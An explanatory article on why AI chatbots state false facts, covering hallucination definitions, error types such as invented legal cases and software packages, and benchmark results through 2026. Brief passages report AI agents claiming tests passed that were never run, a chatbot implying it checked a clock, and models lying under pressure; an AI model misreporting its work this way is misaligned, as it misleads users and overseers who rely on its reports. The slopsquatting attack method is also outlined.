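# Why AI Systems Get Facts Wrong, and Whether Developers Could Choose to Stop It

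## What it takes for an AI system to be right about the world

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on an enormous body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and some of what they produce is false. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that on 11 November 2025 they asked all three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't match the initials, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began its reply with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

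All three answers are wrong. PGGB is the PanGenome Graph Builder, a genomics tool that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) present in *Building pangenome graphs*. It aligns many genomes and builds a graph of where they differ. The initials also fit the Production Guild of Great Britain. A careful human assistant would have said "I don't know" or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation, but none of the chatbots did either. An older Claude model answered "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist, according to *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT.

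### How developers make a language model, and how people use it

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text, without checking a list of facts at any step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

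The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first set them in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text from a vast collection, much of it from the internet. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The training program takes a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts the weights to make that token more probable. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of one half incurs a penalty of about 0.69, and one in a hundred incurs about 4.6. Repeating these adjustments over an immense number of examples produces a base model.

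Truth enters that process only indirectly. The training text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model earns credit for matching what people wrote. A base model that receives the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" may well continue with an invented date, since a date is what normally follows such words. (Facts that follow no pattern produce errors of this kind even when the training text contains no mistakes, for statistical reasons.)

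A base model is also a poor assistant because it continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question can be another question. Developers turn it into something people can talk to in later stages of training, called post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can reflect what human raters prefer or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, whether software finds the result correct. Developers have also trained many recent models to write out their reasoning before the final answer. Reducing false statements is one aim of post-training, but it competes with others.

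The public uses a product built around the finished model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Web access matters a good deal for factual questions because a model without it has only its weights and the user's message to work from, and the weights hold nothing about events after training. A system with web access can search for documents and add them to the model's input before the answer begins, a step known as retrieval. The model then computes its next tokens from the question and the documents together. This allows grounding, meaning that a reader can check a statement against a particular piece of evidence. The model still produces words in the same way, however, and can misreport a document in its input.

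### Error, honesty and confidence

A factual error is any statement by a model that does not match the world or the source the model received. A hallucination is a plausible, confident-sounding factual error. If it invents a specific item, such as a court case, a reference or a date, it is a fabrication. All three PGGB answers are fabrications. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that hallucination in models is fundamentally unlike the human perceptual experience. It also mentions a rival definition, under which a hallucination is any output that lacks support in the training data or the prompt. The two definitions usually cover the same answers, but an invented answer that happens to be true would be a hallucination only under the rival definition.

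A truthful system says only what is true, while an honest one says only what its own information supports. Suppose an automatic weather reporter gets its readings from a station whose wind gauge has jammed at zero, and nothing in the data reveals the fault. If the reporter announces during a gale that there is no wind, it is being honest, but the announcement is false. (The jammed gauge comes from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), which uses it for a different purpose.) A system can also say something true without being honest. If a model with no information about someone's birthday answers "September 10", it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, but it has no grounds for the answer even when it is.

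In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A system is truthful if it states only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. They prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because outsiders can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for a program to believe something. They also see a loophole in the honesty standard, because a system rewarded in training both for honesty and for stating some useful falsehood can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

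The trouble with "belief" is practical as well as philosophical. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes read what a model assesses as true from its internal workings, and that where they can't, honesty has no operational definition. Judging honesty by the information available to a model helps a little, because one can ask whether anything in the training text or the input supported the answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty and accuracy separately across a range of models and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most of the leading models scored well on tests of truthfulness but still showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure.

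*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) uses a broader sense of honesty, in which an act is honest to the extent that it gives the other party real reasons for trust. In this sense, someone who says only what she believes can still be dishonest by withholding what the listener needs. That is a reasonable account of honesty between people, but the narrower sense is enough for sorting factual errors.

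Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. This doesn't require much knowledge of the weather. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, though the forecasts wouldn't be very useful. Similarly, a model can have little knowledge and still estimate accurately how little it has. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

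Declining in this way, or saying "I don't know", is called abstention. A factual question can therefore get a right answer, a wrong answer, or no answer. Accuracy, usually defined as correct answers divided by all questions asked, doesn't distinguish between the last two. Models also don't always abstain when asked to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

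### What developers choose and what nobody can yet do

People who see these errors as a problem disagree about whether companies could fix them by choosing to. Some think companies could build accurate systems but have put other things first. The Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz, quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, says that AI gets things wrong "because it wasn't designed to get it right". She also says that an AI doesn't understand the world because it doesn't inhabit it, which sounds less like something a company could choose to change. Others think nobody knows how to build an accurate system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experts agree that current systems cannot produce text free of false statements with very high reliability. The report adds that existing techniques lower failure rates, but not enough for many high-stakes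 uses.

In a 2025 explanation of hallucination, OpenAI calls it a "fundamental challenge for all large language models" but also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. These statements are compatible because they answer different questions, and each side of the dispute can be partly right.

The first claim is that known settings reduce errors, with known tradeoffs. A "setting" here means anything a developer can choose using existing methods, in training or in the product, such as how confident a model must be before it answers, whether the system searches the web, or whether a second process checks the draft. Kalai and colleagues tried one of the simplest in February 2026. They had a model answer each question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. On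 SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, this lowered GPT-5's share of correct answers from 49% to 42%. The published scores imply that its wrong answers fell much further, from about 44% of questions to about 14%. Three other leading models also gave fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Across the four models, the check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for each correct answer lost. It also required extra computation, since the model ran three times per question.

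This crude method produced a large improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing can be done, at least for questions of this type. But GPT-5 still got about one question in seven wrong. The check only detects disagreement, so it misses a false answer when the model gives the same one twice.

The second claim, that some error remains at every setting, is false if taken literally. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. A developer could ship that model, but nobody would use it. The claim is therefore interesting only for settings at which the system still answers a useful share of people's questions, and how large that share must be depends on the job.

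Some questions, such as a person's unlisted date of birth, have no available answer. They keep any system's accuracy below 100%, but a system can decline to answer them rather than say something false, so not every gap in a model's knowledge should count as part of the remaining error. The errors that test the second claim are those a system still makes when it is free to decline and has good reason to. They occur when the signal that should have triggered an abstention, a search or a correction was missing or wrong.

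A particular kind of factual error is in a product by choice if some known setting would remove it and still leave a useful system; otherwise, it is an unsolved problem. To tell which, we have to measure which errors each setting removes, how many answers and customers are lost, and how much extra computing time and money the setting requires.

Whether a developer's choice to allow an error is wrong depends on how much harm the error could do. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym, which does little damage, with a false statement about how much weight a lift can carry. A company might reasonably accept the first kind of error so that its system can answer more questions, and still be reckless to accept the second.

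The boundary between the two categories also moves. Developers may be able to prevent an error in 2026 that no setting could remove in 2021. Evans and colleagues, who think perfect truthfulness is impossible in practice, proposed a standard that shifts in a similar way. They said AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that the AI of the day should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. Under that standard, developers are responsible for more errors as methods improve.

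## The forms that factual error takes

A chatbot that invents a court case and one that misreads a contract both make factual errors, but a user needs different checks to catch them. Many of these errors do no damage until somebody relies on them, so when examining public incidents it helps to separate what the model got wrong from what a person failed to check.

### Invented references and court cases

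The best-known errors are fabrications. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, describes the most famous one. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against the airline Avianca, and their filing cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 because they had failed to check the cases and had then "doubled down" when questioned.

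Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives totals of 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The count is worldwide, but coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

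Charlotin doesn't think that is very many cases, and he credits better models and tools for a recent decline. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin apparently keeps finding decisions long after courts issue them, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, several hundred more than the database held in mid-December 2025.

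The database doesn't measure how often models invent cases. Apart from a few judgement calls, it includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers deleted before filing. Nearly every entry therefore involves a person's failure as well as a model's. How much blame the person deserves varies. Vaquill AI, a legal software company, counted 885 US entries involving people without lawyers and 587 involving lawyers, who have a professional duty to read what they cite.

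Deloitte made the same mistake outside court. In July 2025 it gave the Australian government a A$440,000 report for which a model had invented academic references and a quotation from a federal court judgment. Nobody at Deloitte caught the errors before delivery. The firm later submitted a corrected version, and in October 2025 it agreed to refund part of the fee.

A user can catch an invented reference by looking it up somewhere the model can't influence, then reading the cited text. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that Free Law Project, a US non-profit, builds for checking AI output against court records. Asking the chatbot for a copy doesn't verify the reference, as the lawyers in the Avianca case found out.

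### Invented software packages

When an AI model invents a software package, an attacker can create a real one with the same name. Programmers install shared code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, the attacker asks popular models for code, collects the package names they invent, and uploads malicious software under those names. A programmer who later receives the same suggestion and runs the install command gets the attacker's code.

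In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often models invent software package names by giving about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions in their answers referred to packages that didn't exist, about the same rate as for commercial models in 2024. Of 2,282 distinct invented names, only 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

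Larger attacks have happened, though it is hard to say how much AI contributed to them. Koi's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* describes 126 malicious packages that had stolen programmers' credentials since August 2025 and had more than 86,000 downloads. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages*, the attacker chose names to exploit models' tendency to invent packages. But the download count doesn't show how many people found the packages through an AI suggestion. In August 2026 another attacker published more than 700 malicious npm packages in 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* leaves open whether those names came from a model or a random generator.

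The clearest evidence that AI agents act on invented package names comes from a harmless test. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered "react-codeshift", a name that a model had made up. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 code repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it. People had copied the instruction from one another without checking it, and some agents were trying to follow it. When an agent installs packages on its own, people lose their last chance to notice the error.

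A package that a model recommends can exist and still be the wrong one, so the usual advice to confirm that it exists before installing it isn't enough. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a model that recommends "tabula" for extracting tables from PDF files. The PyPI package with that name formats text tables, has nothing to do with PDFs and was last updated in 2012. The right package is "tabula-py". *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found the same problem more widely in a test of coding models that run on a user's own machine. The test software flagged 179 of 823 package mentions as hallucinated, but the paper reports that about half of the flagged names did exist and had suspicious details. It is safer to start from the project's own documentation and check who publishes the package and when they last updated it.

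### Misreporting a document

A model can also contradict a document, or add something the document doesn't contain. In 2023 ChatGPT summarized a legal complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. The complaint concerned freedom of speech, but the summary described an embezzlement case against Mark Walters, a radio host, and gave him a post at the foundation that he had never held. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. A model that has only a link or a title can write as confidently as one that has the full text, so users can't tell from the style of a summary whether the model had the document.

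A check that catches invented documents can miss errors about real ones. In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and misstated the law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to revising the brief with an AI tool and filed a correction, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The tool produced the first error, but the lawyer had been specifically warned before filing the correction. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations are also frequent in Charlotin's database, though Social Science Space ranks them behind fabricated citations.

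To catch this kind of error, a user can ask for the exact passage that supports a claim and then search the document for those words. This check won't reveal what a summary left out, such as an exception two paragraphs later. Even legal research tools that fetch real documents hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites.

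### Repeating common misconceptions

Some false answers repeat people's mistakes. If the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis appears often enough in the training text, a model that predicts text well will tend to repeat it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such answers imitative falsehoods and presents a test to measure them.

"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested language models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. The researchers tried the first batch on the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and dropped the questions it reliably got right, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write 380 more, without trying them on the model first. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The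 best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of that model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Surprisingly, larger models generally did worse. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues argued that larger models were better at imitating what people write, including superstitions.

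Another possible explanation was that odd wording caused GPT-3's errors, since the researchers had selected many of the questions specifically for that model. To test this, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. Larger models did better on those versions, so the form of the questions wasn't the main problem. Larger models were also less truthful in a separate family that had played no part in the selection.

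That trend did not last. In January 2025, *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, found that the highest scorers were now often the most capable models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Even among base models, scores seemed to rise with size, but base models still did much worse than chat models of similar general ability. Post-training had apparently done a lot to suppress the myths, so developers have already learned to reduce this form of error.

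The size of the improvement is less certain, because the multiple-choice test has a flaw. In September 2026 *Judging by the Cover* showed that a simple classifier using six features of the wording, such as length and hedging, could pick the true answer from a pair 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. The strongest clue was that 25% of true answers opened with a negation, against 6% of false ones. A model could therefore score well partly by recognising the style of a debunking. After the researchers cut the test from 790 pairs to 476 to remove most of these clues, models still ranked in nearly the same order, so comparisons between them are more reliable than their scores. The flaw doesn't undermine the main 2021 result, because in that test the models wrote their own answers and people judged them.

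Misconceptions are among the hardest errors for a user to notice, because the user may share them and a web search may turn up many pages that repeat them. Looking for the original evidence, such as a medical trial or the text of a law, helps more than counting how many sources agree.

### Accepting a false premise

Sometimes the falsehood is in the question, and the model answers as though it were true. The data scientist Teresa Kubacka made up a physical phenomenon, the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", and asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT explained it and supplied citations plausible enough that she checked whether she had accidentally named something real.

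How a person phrases a falsehood can affect whether a model answers correctly. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small language model, on 25 facts. For each fact, it asked the same question with a matching falsehood presented in five different ways. The model answered wrongly on 29 of the 125 prompts, or 23%, but got all 20 control questions with true premises right. The errors were concentrated in prompts that presupposed the falsehood. Every fact appeared in every framing, so harder facts can't explain the difference. Because the test covered only one small model, the 23% error rate is weak evidence about leading systems.

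False premises overlap with sycophancy, where a model fits its answer to what the user seems to want to hear, but a user can include a false premise without wanting any particular answer. The remedy is to ask about the assumption first. "Is there such a thing as a cycloidal inverted electromagnon?" leaves much more room for the answer "no" than "How does it work?"

### Defending an early mistake

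A model bases each new word on its own earlier words as well as the user's, so one mistake makes others more likely. If an answer begins with a wrong "Yes", the rest will usually give reasons for it, as texts that begin with "Yes" tend to do. Zhang, Press and colleagues described such hallucinations as snowballing in a 2024 paper.

The same thing can happen across a whole conversation. When a user asked about "Harold Coward's idea of dynamic canonicity", ChatGPT invented a book of that name and attributed it to Coward, a scholar of religion. When the user pressed the point, ChatGPT kept insisting that the book was real. Something similar happened in the Avianca case, where a request for copies of non-existent court decisions led to more invented text.

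Arguing with the model is therefore a poor way to find out whether it was right. A better test is to open a new conversation and ask about the doubtful claim alone, so the earlier answer is not part of the input. It also helps to ask for the working before the answer, particularly in arithmetic.

### Reporting work that never happened

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps using tools, for example by editing files and running programs. At the end it usually writes a report, which is generated like its other text and can state that all the tests passed when the agent never ran them.

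Even a chatbot without tools can make this kind of error. *The Polite Liar* (2025) reproduces an exchange from October 2024 in which a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model answered 3:47 PM, falsely implying that it had consulted a clock. When the user pointed out that it had no real-time access, it apologised and agreed that it shouldn't have given a specific time.

Agents can also be wrong about work they really did. In 2026 Vangala, Gehani and Malik examined projects written by three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, along with the agents' own lists of the packages each project needed. Only 68.3% of the projects ran on a clean system with the listed packages installed. The agents often left out packages that their code used, a mistake that is easy to miss on a computer that already has those packages.

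Users can check an agent's report against the log of commands that the surrounding software keeps, or run the tests themselves. Asking the agent whether it did the work produces another report that also needs checking.

### Giving different answers to the same question

DeepSeek's three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday were an example of inconsistency. The program often picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Small changes in wording can also change the answer. If a question has only one right answer and two replies conflict, at least one of them is false. Inconsistency is therefore unusually easy to detect, even for a user who doesn't know the right answer, provided the user asks the question in more than one conversation.

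Asking a different model can expose errors that one model makes consistently. In Churilov's test, two models shared, on average, only about 22% of all the package names that either had invented. A second model would therefore often suggest something else, and the user would know to look further. But all five models invented the same 104 names, perhaps because they had learned from the same tutorials, and a second model could repeat those errors.

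## How often current systems are wrong

Language models have no single hallucination rate, because the rate depends on the test. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7% in October 2025, according to TheDayAfterAI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*, on a test in which the model summarises a document it has just received. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports 91% for a later Google model, on a test of hard questions that the model must answer from memory. The 91% figure also leaves out every question the model got right, so the two rates can't be compared directly.

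### What the main tests count

OpenAI published SimpleQA in 2024. Each of its questions has one short answer that shouldn't change over time, such as a name or a date. The writers favoured questions that OpenAI's models at the time got wrong. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

People calculate a "hallucination rate" in several ways, which give different figures for the same replies. In Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 declined about 7% of SimpleQA questions and got about 44% wrong. Those wrong answers made up 47% of the questions it attempted and 86% of the questions it did not get right, including those it declined.

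Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the last of these calculations in AA-Omniscience, probably the most widely quoted test of its kind. According to Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a program writes the questions from reliable sources and people review them, so the test can grow faster than one written by hand. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software and other fields, according to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The current version has 3,000. The model gets one attempt at each question and can't use tools such as web search, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

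Google DeepMind's FACTS suite combines four tasks into one accuracy score: answering from memory, answering with a search tool, answering questions about images, and writing answers that stick to a supplied document. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8% and that no model reached 70%. The remaining 31% is not the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro told users something false. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that accuracy on image questions was below 50%, which lowered the overall scores, and that models did much better with search than from memory. It adds that the memory questions use Wikipedia as the answer key, so errors in Wikipedia could cause answers to be graded incorrectly.

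Summarization tests are easier because everything the model needs is in its input. The 0.7% figure comes from a leaderboard run by the software company Vectara, which measures the share of summaries that contain something the document doesn't support. A model can do well on that test without having learned many facts, and a summary can pass even if it leaves out the most important point.

Longer work is also more likely to contain an error. If a model got 1% of its claims wrong, independently of one another, a report with 100 claims would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, gives no credit for a task if the response contains even one material hallucination, however good the rest is. This is a much harsher standard than counting errors claim by claim.

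### The arithmetic of AA-Omniscience

In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, had the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores questions the model declined. It is scaled to run from -100 to 100.

The share of wrong answers is the difference between those figures, 79 − 67, or about 12 in every 100 questions. Fable failed to answer 21 correctly, so it declined or only partly answered the other 9. The hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all the responses that were not correct:

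hallucination rate = (accuracy − net score) / (100 − accuracy) = 12 / 21 ≈ 57%

The published scores are whole numbers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

The lowest rate was 4%, which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon achieved at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. For Carbon at high effort, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives an accuracy of 58%, a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. That is about 10% of the 42 that were not answered correctly. The gap from the published 11% is due to rounding, and the real number of wrong answers is probably between 4 and 5. The article also gives Argon's figures, and it gives Claude Opus 5.5's net score and hallucination rate, which are enough to calculate its other figures.

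| Model and reasoning effort | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 4–5 | 37–38 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

When Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time. Carbon does so 11% of the time and otherwise declines or answers in part. But most users never learn which questions a model lacked the answer to. The last column is more useful to them because they want to know whether to believe the answer they see. In that column, Fable's errors are about twice as frequent as Carbon's, which is a much smaller gap.

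The hallucination rate can also be misleading when comparing models. Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, and Fable 5.2 gets many more right.

Whether Fable or Carbon is the better model to ask depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Per 100 questions, Fable gives about 21 more correct answers and 7 or 8 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice for someone who thinks the benefit of two or three correct answers outweighs the harm of one wrong answer. Someone relying on a model's memory for drug doses should probably prefer Carbon, though looking the doses up would be better. The 21-point gap may not be purely a gap in knowledge, because some of Fable's correct answers may have been guesses and Carbon may have declined questions it would have got right.

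A low rate alone is not much of an achievement, because a model that knows almost nothing can score well by declining to answer almost every question. On an older version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. In December 2026 another tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, came third with 8%, ahead of nearly every leading system.

Fable's score measures the product that customers use, which sometimes relies on a second model. Anthropic's software can pass messages that trigger a safety filter to a different model, and the leaderboard tests Fable with that mechanism switched on. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, the software switched models on about 8% of tasks across all its tests, mostly on scientific questions.

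The questions are deliberately difficult and the models can't look anything up, so none of these figures is the chance that a chatbot will get an everyday question wrong. The ranking does seem sound for questions of this kind. Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private, and across 86 models the average net score on the public questions differed from the score on the private ones by only 0.2 points. That gap would probably be larger if developers had trained their models on the public questions.

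### A year of change

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score just above zero. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a version from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

Google's models changed the most in how they handle questions they can't answer. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, got 54% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, so it answered about 40 in every 100 questions wrongly. The same model led the FACTS suite a few weeks later. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out in early 2026 and scored 55% with a net score of 33 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which means about 22 wrong answers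 per 100 questions. By the end of September, Gemini 4 Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so it answered 7 or 8 in every 100 questions wrongly.

In less than a year, Google cut wrong answers by about four-fifths and lost about four points of accuracy. The newer models declined questions that earlier versions would have answered wrongly, but they hadn't learned many more facts. The test scores can't show how Google did this, but they are strong evidence that a developer can greatly reduce this kind of error, at least on short questions with definite answers.

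In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the test, which has half as many questions. Most models' net scores fell, but Argon's rose from 42 to 46, and its hallucination rate dropped from 15% to 4%. Unless Google altered the model that month, the new questions explain the whole drop, so comparing Gemini 3 Pro's 88% directly with Argon's 4% overstates Google's improvement. Carbon, which only has scores on the new version, got 10 more questions right per 100 than Argon but also 2 or 3 more wrong.

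OpenAI's newer model also gives fewer wrong answers while getting more questions right. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 got 57% right with a net score of 20, so it gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. On the same version of the test, GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a net score of 43, or about 20 wrong answers per 100. It still guessed on roughly half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

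Anthropic's models moved the other way for part of the year. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 had a better net score than Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) similarly found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about two more correct answers and about two more wrong ones, so its net score was unchanged, although a company that advertised only accuracy could have called this an improvement.

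Increasing model size and reasoning effort improves most AI scores but has less effect here. Larger models know more, but they are not reliably better at declining to answer, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. A model that works longer on a mathematics problem can find its own mistakes, but if it never learned someone's date of birth, more thinking won't produce the date and may only make its guess more convincing.

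### Asking the same question again

AA-Omniscience tests a model on each question only once, so it doesn't measure consistency. People who rely on a model every day also need to know whether a question it answers correctly today will get a correct answer tomorrow.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on questions that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The Google team wrote 544 prompts in families of four closely related versions and ran 18 models on them repeatedly. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, and given four tries they could solve every family. But the same five averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across both repeated runs and related versions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came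 first with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). At the other end, one model scored 80 points lower on the strict standard than on the lenient one.

So the leading models can do nearly all of these tasks, and most of their remaining failures are on tasks they sometimes get right. That is a different problem from lacking a fact, and declining more often would not be a sensible fix, because users want an assistant to do simple tasks like counting mugs.

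The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general, because the team kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five recent models failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. A person who only types questions to a chatbot should therefore see fewer of these failures than the overall score suggests.

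In a similar test for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots 22 questions of public importance every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The common errors were presenting old figures or policies as current and stating a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as though it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one failed to give a coherent answer at all.

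The study has only 22 questions, too few to give a general error rate, but unlike AA-Omniscience it covers facts that depend on place and date. A statement about benefits or voting can be true in England and false in Scotland, or true last year and false now. Training a model to say "I don't know" more often does little to prevent these errors, because the model has learned an answer and has no sign that it is out of date.

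### Which weaknesses newer models have lost

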